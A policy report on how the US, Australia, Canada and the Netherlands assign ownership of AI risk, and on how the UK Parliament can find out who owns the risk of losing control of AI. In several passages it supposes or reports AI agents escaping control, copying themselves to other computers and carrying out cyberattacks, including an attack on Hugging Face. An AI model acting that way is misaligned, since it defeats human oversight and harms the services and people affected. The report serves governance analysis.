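Every US federal agency except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies must list its AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list. The combined list for 2025 has about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

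Some of that growth came from better counting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting. Without NASA, the total would have increased by about 50%. The total also includes projects that agencies were still developing or had retired, so the number of tools in operation was lower.

Agencies classed roughly 430 of the uses (12%) as high-impact. They presumed another 110 were high-impact but then decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she considers extremely narrow.

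Outsiders can at least see and question those 110 decisions. In the UK, where ministers have no complete count of the AI tools in use, nobody outside a department would know it had made such a decision.

### AI risks to American infrastructure

The closest American equivalent to the UK's lead departments is a system for protecting critical infrastructure, such as water, power and hospitals. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that the Department of Homeland Security coordinates 16 sectors through its cyber agency and shares leadership with other departments. The Treasury, for instance, leads on financial services, much as its British counterpart does. The departments' partnerships with industry are voluntary.

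In October 2023 President Biden ordered these lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and then every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the first 17 assessments. In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the GAO checked them against six basic steps:

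| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 |
| List the uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
| Work out the level of each risk | 0 |
| List ways to reduce the risks | 16 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 |

Only one of the 17 assessments estimated any likelihoods, and none combined likelihood with impact, as the UK does when it scores its national risks. The agencies could describe what AI did in their sectors and suggest safeguards, but they couldn't show which risk should get funding first. Ten of the assessments did not link the safeguards to the risks at all.

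The agencies blamed the short deadline, the speed of change and a lack of data. These are fair excuses for an unreliable estimate. The GAO also found a simpler cause. Homeland Security did not ask for likelihood or a level of risk in the template it gave the agencies, and most agencies followed the template, so they left these out.

The audit does not reveal which agencies or sectors had which faults, because the assessments might be sensitive. Withholding these details protects the infrastructure, but Congress can't use the published version to question the department that did worst.

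Homeland Security agreed to fix its guidance and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. It had already improved the template in August 2024, but some gaps remained. But after taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required the assessments (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). In March he ordered a review of infrastructure policy, and Homeland Security told the GAO that no agency could develop a sector assessment until the review ended.

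In July 2026 the GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with a new completion date of 31 March 2027. If the department meets that date, the guidance will be two years late and the first assessments will be more than three years old. The United States therefore has a named lead agency for every sector but apparently no current programme for assessing how AI might affect those sectors. The British Treasury had a similar but milder problem when it was slow to start AI stress tests.

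Like the British list of lead departments, the American system does not clearly put any agency in charge of an escaped AI agent before it reaches a particular sector. Homeland Security's guidance covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI that is badly designed or installed. If an escaped agent damaged a power station, an agency could place it in the last category.

### Who leads on frontier AI in the United States

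On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The single page commits them to four layers of protection, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describe:

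- controls on the models, including some to stop them hacking or gaining access they should not have
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- a review by the company's board

The division of work is fairly clear, but all of the work takes place inside the companies or under contracts they sign. The accord makes each developer responsible for the risk from its own models. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported that the pledge was voluntary and seemed to have no legal force, and that Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI.

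The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, and to set control standards and hold board reviews in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These dates make the promise easier to check, but the government apparently could not penalise a company under the accord for missing one.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None of the four is from Homeland Security, although that department coordinates the protection of infrastructure.

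Unlike the UK, the United States therefore has a recognisable person to question. Clayton's responsibilities are less clear. When Trump announced the force, he didn't explain what authority it would have, and by early October nothing published had given it a role in enforcing the accord. None of the announcements appears to name the official who would run the response if an AI agent escaped and caused serious damage.

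The task force's first job is to study the problem and report within 120 days, which puts the deadline in February 2027. At its first meeting, it asked the President's science advisers to assess AI risk in three areas: cyber attacks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The last could cover loss of control, which the UK's published risk assessments leave out. It matters a great deal whether the advisers recommend an owner for each risk as well as describing it.

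In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. The Justice Department set up a separate task force to coordinate its prosecutions and civil cases involving AI, and the task force is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges, which should prevent two offices from pursuing the same case. But it deals mainly with misuse, and mostly after somebody has broken the law.

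The states may do more to hold companies responsible. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the July attack on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. A court could eventually decide whether OpenAI should pay for the harm, but it could not have coordinated the response while the agents were still active.

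### Australia: an owner for each use

Australia has good reason to care about who is responsible for automated decisions. Its government's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Blycha and colleagues cite the royal commission on the scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm on a large scale without adequate legal control. Robodebt did not use advanced AI, so a rule covering only frontier models would not have applied to it.

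Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the federal government, issued the first version of its AI policy in 2024. It required each agency to publish a transparency statement and name an official accountable for carrying out the policy. A second version, which took effect in December 2025, also requires agencies to assign an accountable owner to each AI use that meets certain criteria, keep an internal register of those uses and complete an impact assessment.

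On paper, the accountable official makes sure that the agency follows the policy, while the owner of a use is responsible for one tool. If a tool that sorted tax returns began to make mistakes, its owner would have to deal with them, and the official would have to ask whether other tools had the same fault.

The public sees much less of this than the agency does. A transparency statement describes an agency's general approach to AI, so a reader usually can't look up a particular tool or find out who is responsible for it. The American inventory is better for that purpose, despite its doubtful classifications.

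An audit of Australia's tax office showed why individual owners were needed. The Australian National Audit Office reported in early 2025 that the tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024, and that about three quarters of them had no completed data ethics assessment. The audit covers a period before the first policy took effect, so it can't show whether the policy solved the problem.

In November 2024, a Senate committee on adopting AI recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the economy, not just in government. The government's December 2025 plan relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

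Australia's national crisis framework assigns a lead minister to particular types of crisis. The 2024 edition does not seem to have listed AI as a separate type. It covered cyber incidents, so a cyber attack that used AI would have had a lead minister, but it was unclear who would have led the response to an escaped AI agent that fitted none of the listed types. The framework may have changed since.

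### Canada: a score that decides who must approve

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, gives the clearest link between the size of a risk and the seniority of the person who accepts it. The assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into use. This is a questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a score, which sets the impact level:

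| Level | Score, as a share of the maximum | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | The deputy head, who is the department's top official |
| IV | Over 75% | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points on these questions, the impact score falls by 15%.

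Suppose a system scores 55% for impact, or level III. Good answers to the second set of questions, on safeguards, would cut this to about 47% (55 × 0.85), or level II. The deputy head would no longer have to approve the system, and the department could let it make decisions without direct human involvement, which the directive does not allow at level III. One or two generous answers about safeguards could remove two of the strongest protections, so somebody outside the project should check those answers first.

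The immigration department published an assessment that placed a system for sorting visitor visa applications at level II. The system picks out straightforward applications that can move faster, and officers deal with the rest. It can't refuse anyone, which is a good reason for a moderate score. But applicants it doesn't pick may wait longer, so the department still needs to check whether the system treats similar people differently.

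In November 2025 Canada also published its first federal AI register, which lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The register covers more kinds of AI than the directive, which applies only to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Readers can use the register to find out that a system exists and the assessment to see how risky the department thinks it is.

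Responsibility for national risk is less clear. Canada appointed a minister for AI in 2025 and has had an AI safety institute since 2024, while its public safety department coordinates the federal response to emergencies. Any of the three could claim a part in an AI emergency. This makes Canada look rather like the UK, although the government may have assigned a lead.

### The Netherlands: a public register and an outside count

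The Netherlands has had a public algorithm register since 2022. It lists tools used by ministries, councils and other public bodies, with a description of each and the organisation responsible. The register depends on organisations choosing to fill it in, and the Netherlands Court of Audit tested how well that had worked.

In October 2024 the court reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% of the 433 appeared in the public register.

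The count included experiments as well as systems in everyday use, so some of the gaps are less serious than they look. It was also a survey, so it missed any tools that organisations had forgotten. Even so, it shows roughly how much of the government's AI the register covers, which nobody can calculate for the British transparency records.

Unlike the other three governments, the Netherlands is covered by European law that partly settles who is responsible for frontier AI. The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models legal duties, with extra ones for models that pose a systemic risk. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that the European Commission, its AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. The EU has delayed or changed several of the separate duties for high-risk systems.

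Someone in the Dutch government would still have to run the response to an attack, because an EU regulator can't replace a national lead department. This report leaves open how the Dutch national risk analysis treats AI and whether it makes anyone responsible for the risk.

### The four answers compared

| Government | Who owns the risk of a department's own AI | What the public can see | Who owns the risk of frontier AI to the country |
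|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The official who signs the impact assessment, for high-impact uses | An inventory of individual uses | Each developer, voluntarily; Clayton's task force coordinates but has no clear powers |
| Australia | An accountable owner for certain uses | A general statement from each agency | No AI entry apparent in the 2024 crisis framework; position in 2026 unconfirmed |
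| Canada | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | A register and individual assessments | Unconfirmed |
| Netherlands | The organisation that uses the tool | A register, very incomplete in 2024 | The EU regulates developers; the Dutch lead is unconfirmed |

The United States defines responsibility for the risks of AI that departments use more clearly than responsibility for national AI risk, and Australia and Canada probably do too. There is too little evidence to tell whether the Netherlands does. The difference makes sense because a government can assign the risk of its own tools with an internal order but has much less power over a company's frontier model.

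Making someone clearly responsible for a task does not guarantee that it gets done. American agencies had chief AI officers and a year's notice, but several had nothing to show by the deadline. Prabhakar and colleagues make the same distinction in their comparison of national policies, which measures what governments have written down, not whether they enforce it. Most of the evidence here on Australia and Canada is about the written rules, so their systems may be less orderly in practice than they appear.

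The problem probably extends beyond these four. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker on accountability and on checking that people follow the rules. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

The UK could copy several of these measures without waiting for a new law. The American signature and cut-off date would give the UK's advisory toolkit some force, and Canada's levels would show when a permanent secretary or minister has to approve a tool. An independent count like the Dutch one would then show how many tools had gone through neither check. None of the four is as good a model for dealing with an escaped AI agent.

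## How Parliament and the public can find out who is responsible

No public document names the owner of the risk that people will lose control of an AI system. An outsider who wants to know has to ask. These are the main ways to do so in the UK:

| Method | Who can use it | What it can compel | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | MPs and peers who are not ministers | A published reply, by convention | Anything the minister declines to disclose |
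| Select committee | The committee's members | Papers and most witnesses in the UK | Witnesses abroad and, usually, secret papers |
| National Audit Office report | The auditors choose the subject, but anyone can suggest one | Access to departments' documents | Whether a policy is a good idea |
| Annual resilience statement | Ministers give it and MPs question them | Nothing by law | Risks that ministers leave out |
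| Appointment letter for a major project | Anyone can read it | The official must answer to MPs for the project | Risks that belong to no project |
| Freedom of information request | Anyone, in any country | Recorded information that no exemption covers | The intelligence agencies, and anything nobody wrote down |

### Questions, audits and requests

The easiest method is a written question. An MP sends it to one department and normally gets a published answer within about a week. The MP has to guess which department to ask, but a wrong guess can still help identify the right one, because the department may transfer the question to whichever accepts responsibility for the subject. Ministers can refuse to answer on grounds of cost or national security, or reply at length without answering, and the Speaker can't make them give a better answer.

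Oral questions are even easier to avoid. In the Lords on 22 January 2026, a peer asked which mechanisms would keep people in control of increasingly autonomous AI. The minister mentioned the Moon landing, Henry Ford and a £500 million investment in British AI, but did not name a mechanism. The minister had also told peers that the AI Security Institute would do all necessary safety tests before any product came out, although companies can refuse those tests.

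The National Audit Office has a legal right to see departments' documents, so it can collect figures that ministers have not. Its 2024 survey of AI in government led to a report by the Public Accounts Committee a year later, and the committee then pressed the accounting officer for progress. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises the May reply from DSIT's most senior official, which postponed most of the deadlines from early 2026 to the autumn or later. By the end of July the department no longer existed, so others must now meet its commitments. The auditors can't question a policy's aims, so they could report that nobody had rehearsed for an escaped AI agent, but not that ministers were tolerating too much risk.

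In 2022 the government promised Parliament an annual statement on resilience. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, gave the first in December 2023. The statement gives MPs a chance to ask the minister about anything it leaves out. They had good reason to ask about AI in July 2026, when the Cabinet Office's report on resilience treated AI only as a longer-term challenge.

Appointment letters are the closest British equivalent to a public notice of who owns a risk. The government publishes one for the senior responsible owner of each of its biggest projects, setting out the official's objectives and the limits of their authority. Most civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee speak for their minister, but these owners answer for the project themselves. However, the risk of an escaped AI agent doesn't have a budget and an end date, as a project does. The new programme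 for responding to incidents with AI agents might qualify as a major project, in which case the public would learn who was building the response, but not who owned the risk.

Members of the public can use the Freedom of Information Act without help from an MP, and a department has 20 working days to reply. Narrow requests have the best chance. Officials could probably refuse to release the whole AI risk register by citing national security or the need for private policy advice. They could also refuse if finding the information would take more than 24 hours of work. They would find it much harder to withhold the job title of the senior official responsible for the loss-of-control entries, or the date of the last review. Anyone who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, but this can take many months.

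The Act covers the Cabinet Office, where the AI Security Institute now sits, but not GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre. People also can't use the Act to obtain records that don't exist. In October the government told MPs that its financial systems didn't allow it to publish its annual spending on digital transformation, according to the Science and Technology Committee.

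For a tool that a department uses itself, an outsider can start with the algorithmic transparency record, which has a field for the senior responsible owner. No such record exists for national AI risks, so MPs have had to rely mostly on questions.

### A question about loss of control

On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis replied five days later that the government kept all the register's risks under review, treated AI as a chronic risk and covered it in the Chronic Risks Analysis. He added that DSIT's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios.

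Narayan's answer in January had left it unclear whether anyone still used the register. Jarvis confirmed that the register existed and that officials had already thought about loss of control.

But he did not answer Mohamed yes or no, and the documents he cited were little help. The Chronic Risks Analysis is public, but its AI entry doesn't mention loss of control. The public can't read the AI risk register, which does include it. Mohamed had to wait until July for an answer, when the new National Risk Register came out and had no entry for loss of control.

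A related question, also from 20 February, asked DSIT whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Narayan replied on 5 March that the AI Security Institute deepens understanding of the risks, works with companies and national security experts, and makes the evaluation of risk more rigorous. He did not say whether the modelling was adequate. He also did not mention his own department's AI risk register, although Jarvis had cited it eight days earlier.

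The institute's tests are only part of a risk model. They can show that an AI agent is able to copy itself to another computer. To model the risk, somebody also has to estimate how often an agent might do this outside a test, how far it would spread and which services would stop. Narayan didn't say in the answer whether anyone had made those estimates.

These follow-up questions would have closed most of the gaps:

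| Question | Department to ask in February | What a straight answer would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Which department leads if people lose control of an AI system? | Cabinet Office | Whether there is a lead at all |
| What is the job title of the official who owns the loss-of-control entries in the AI risk register? | DSIT | Who has to keep the risk assessed |
| On what date did officials last review those entries? | DSIT | Whether the assessment is current |
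| Does the National Security Risk Assessment include an acute loss-of-control scenario? | Cabinet Office | Whether departments must plan for one |
| Has the government estimated how likely such a scenario is, and did outside experts check the estimate? | DSIT | Whether there is any modelling to call adequate |

Each question has a short factual answer, so a vague reply would be obvious. A minister asked what the government "will include" can easily reply that the matter is under review, and one asked what "assessment" a department has made can easily describe its institutions instead. An MP should also submit the questions separately, because a minister who receives five at once can concentrate on the easiest.

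The Cabinet Office is now the natural place to send all five questions, and a sixth on which department has held the AI risk register since July. Few people there will remember the original answers. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* notes that Burnham replaced all eight of the department's ministers, although Jarvis, who had left in June, came back. The new ministers still have to answer for what the department told Parliament before they arrived.

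### What two committees learned

At a hearing, MPs can repeat a question until they get an answer. Narayan appeared before the human rights committee on the day that Jarvis replied to Mohamed. Onwurah, who attended as a guest, asked him whether he was responsible for AI across government or only within DSIT (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026).

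Narayan replied that he was "definitely not responsible" for how public services used AI. That was the job of Ian Murray, another minister in the same department. Each department was responsible for its own ethical standards, and the Government Digital Service set common ones. Onwurah asked what powers the service had to enforce them. Narayan didn't know, because the subject was outside his portfolio.

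She also asked about the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that the previous science committee had requested in 2023. Narayan described one gap that the government had found, involving chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover. When she pressed him, he admitted that he had not seen an analysis covering the whole of AI. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps.

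This was a fairly honest account of a system in which the AI minister could not answer for the government's own AI. A written question to DSIT would probably not have revealed as much. But much of the hearing's value depended on Narayan's letters, because he offered to write to the committee on seven points and votes in the Lords ended the hearing early.

In July Narayan appeared before the Business and Trade Committee, as recorded in its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a committee member, pointed out that the AI Security Institute had no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Narayan argued that the institute's expertise had given the UK access that no other country outside the United States had, and that ministers should be careful about changing a system that worked. He did not rule out legislation. When Maynard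 said the UK could not stop a dangerous model from being released, Narayan agreed and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either.

Earlier in the hearing, Maynard had asked about the warning of "potentially even existential harms" in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Narayan called this a "pretty low-probability scenario" but said he took it seriously because the impact would be so high. The Government Office for Science had deliberately given its scenarios no likelihoods, so the minister's estimate must have come from somewhere else. "Pretty low" could mean 0.1%, which scores 1 on the government's scale for national risks, or 4%, which scores 3. Nobody asked the obvious follow-up questions of who had made the estimate and whether it appeared in any risk assessment.

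The two men also disagreed about how thoroughly the institute had tested recent models. Maynard cited limits on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed this, said the institute had evaluated all the core recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and offered to send the committee more detail.

The assurance Narayan gave in his July evidence was out of date in about two months. In September the institute confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. In October Narayan described weeks of talks to keep the institute's access. Because access can change this quickly, MPs need to ask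 about it regularly.

### Letters and deadlines

Committee chairs can also write to ministers and publish the letters. In her September letter about the attack on Hugging Face, Onwurah asked Narayan four things:

- what the government thought the incident meant for the UK's safety arrangements
- which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether they were adequate
- what ministers had discussed with developers about containing AI systems, and how confident they were in the developers' testing
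- whether voluntary commitments were still enough

There appears to be no published reply to Onwurah's letter. Three days after it, Narayan made a written statement to the Commons about the summer's incidents. The statement covered some of the same issues but didn't go through her questions one by one, so it was hard to tell which he had chosen not to answer.

The Cabinet Office's October promise on near misses suggests that the existing reporting arrangements were inadequate. In November, Burnham was still relying on voluntary cooperation.

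Other committees also had trouble getting prompt replies. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the AI Security Institute had left a request from July unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. These were the results of the three letters:

| Letter | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Onwurah to three departments about the breakup of DSIT, 3 August | 21 August | Three Cabinet ministers replied on 8 September |
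| Onwurah to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack, 4 September | 18 September | No published reply apparent |
| Byrne to the AI Security Institute, 7 September | 15 September | The institute gave evidence on 13 October |

The reply of 8 September was late and incomplete. More than seven weeks after the breakup, the government still had not settled which departments would take on a small number of policy areas and corporate functions, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). Ministers expected to do so by the end of that month.

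When a minister misses a deadline, a committee can publish the unanswered letter, call the minister to a hearing or raise the matter in the Commons, but it can't impose a fine. Byrne's complaint may have helped, since the institute appeared five weeks later.

### Which committee covers AI now

Commons committees are mostly organised by department, so when Burnham broke up DSIT, he also disrupted the committee that scrutinised it. In September the Commons turned the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee into the Science and Technology Committee. Its formal remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The Hansard Society records a similar change in 2009, after an earlier reorganisation.

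The smaller remit is still useful because it lets Onwurah's committee question the Government Office for Science, which produced *AI Scenarios 2030* and helped to write the Chronic Risks Analysis. The committee can ask the office's officials why one document covers loss of control and the other does not. But it no longer has its own department to question about AI policy. When it examined the end of DSIT on 15 September, all six witnesses came from outside government.

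The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has taken over most of the work on AI safety. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, put their evidence to four AI companies, then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry, and *Guardrails for growth* followed five weeks later.

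However, the department this committee oversees is responsible for only part of AI policy. MLex reported that the business department covers growth, innovation and infrastructure, while the Cabinet Office is responsible for the overall strategy. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which usually scrutinises the Cabinet Office, looks at how well the civil service works, according to EIN Presswire's *Select committees*. AI safety is far from its normal subjects. Narayan's joint post gives the business committee a good reason to call him, but the committee has a weaker case for calling the Cabinet Office officials who would manage an emergency.

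The remaining subjects are spread even more widely:

| Committee | Its part of AI |
|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI safety, adoption and governance |
| Science and Technology | The government's scientific advice and, in practice, AI incidents |
| Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs | The Cabinet Office and the civil service |
| Treasury | AI in financial services |
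| Public Accounts | Whether the government's AI is good value |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Effects on people's rights |
| Lords National Resilience | Emergency planning |
| Liaison | Any of these subjects, when the Prime Minister appears |

Evidence can therefore end up in an unexpected place. Anyone who wanted to know what the National Cyber Security Centre had told MPs about frontier models would have to search the Treasury Committee's papers. The committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) is dated 25 June, and its *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026) is dated 16 July. The committee published both on 2 September.

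The AI Taskforce is a particular problem for MPs because so many people help run it. The Cabinet Office announced that Narayan would lead it and Lord Vallance would chair it. The taskforce reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, but Vallance reports directly to Burnham. A Commons committee can order most people in the UK to give evidence, but not a peer. If Vallance declined an invitation, the committee would have to question someone else about his advice.

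The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, avoids the split by questioning the Prime Minister about all areas of policy. LBC reported that Burnham used his first appearance there to reveal the new AI Cabinet committee and the role of AI in the attack on DWP. But the sessions happen only a few times a year and have to cover the whole of government.

The public list of Cabinet committees should at least show who sits on the new AI committee. Research Agenda reported that in September Burnham cut the number of committees from 12 to seven and abolished the one for digital and technology. He kept the resilience committee and put the business secretary on it. MPs should check the next version of the list for the AI committee's members.

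Reorganisation also takes time that MPs would otherwise spend on the risks. The Institute for Government warned that moving responsibilities again would create uncertainty just as DSIT had recovered from the disruption of being created. Lord Tarassenko told peers that a new department would need 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

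MPs could reduce the problem without another reorganisation. Onwurah got some of the year's most revealing answers as a guest of the human rights committee. Her committee and Byrne's could hold joint hearings on AI agents and invite a member of the public administration committee to each one.

### Does secrecy justify hiding the owner?

The arguments for keeping parts of the AI risk register secret also apply to national scenarios. The details could help attackers, some of the evidence is confidential, and officials may be less frank about weak defences if they expect the public to read their advice.

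These reasons for hiding an assessment's contents don't automatically apply to the name of the person who has to keep it up to date.

In its October reply to the science committee, the government declined to identify the departments that had not adopted basic data hygiene. This was defensible, because publishing the names would have shown criminals which departments to attack. By contrast, naming the owner of the loss-of-control risk would show an attacker who has to manage the problem, but not where the defences are weak.

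Naming the department responsible for a risk could sometimes reveal that the government is worried about something it has never discussed in public. That would justify silence about a secret risk, and is presumably why the government leaves a few risks off its list of lead departments. But it would not justify silence about risks the government has already discussed. Jarvis has told Parliament that officials have loss-of-control scenarios, and Narayan has announced plans for dealing with AI agents that cause serious harm.

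Foreign spies might also target the owner. The government can reduce that danger by naming the post rather than the person who holds it, although it is often easy to find out who that is. Hostile states presumably take an interest in senior Cabinet Office officials anyway. The government also publicly names the Home Office as the lead on chemical and biological attacks, and those scenarios must be at least as sensitive.

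One stronger argument for secrecy is that if a military or intelligence unit had the job of stopping an escaped AI agent, naming the unit might reveal how the government planned to do it. In that case, ministers could keep the unit secret but publish the name of the minister who answers for it.

If the government withholds the name of a risk's owner, MPs can't tell whether the risk has an owner at all. For loss of control, that uncertainty probably does more harm than publishing the name would.

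MPs could examine the secret details in private. In the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), the government agreed to seek a new Commons committee to examine spending on nuclear weapons and submarines, a subject too sensitive for ordinary hearings. A similar committee for AI could read the loss-of-control scenario and check that the owner had tested the plan. The Prime Minister appoints the nuclear committee's members, and the main weakness of copying this arrangement for AI would be that he could choose who examined his own government's preparations.

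### The least a public statement should contain

The government could publish everything that MPs need in one row. This example is illustrative, and the Cabinet Office has not publicly accepted the role:

| Risk | Lead department | Minister who answers to Parliament | Risk owner | Duties | Last assessed | Row last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over an AI system | Cabinet Office | Minister for the Cabinet Office | Director general for resilience | Everything except recovery, which each affected department leads for its own services | 20 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |

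The row contains no scenario, score, supplier or threshold, so it gives an attacker almost no useful information. The minister in the example is the head of the department. Narayan might do the daily work, but his joint post would leave MPs unsure which of his two departments he was answering for. The risk owner is a resilience official rather than someone from the AI Taskforce, because the Taskforce also has to promote AI.

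The table needs a column for duties because a department that has agreed only to respond could otherwise deny that it was responsible for prevention. An MP could use the date of the last assessment to spot neglect without seeing the result. The date of the last check shows whether anyone has, since the latest reorganisation, confirmed that the row is correct.

The Cabinet Office could add the row to its list of lead departments, and the minister could repeat it in a written statement to give MPs a dated promise to quote. The Cabinet Office should update the row within a week of any change. If no department has accepted the risk within that week, the row should name the Minister for the Cabinet Office until one does, because the Cabinet Office is responsible for choosing the lead.
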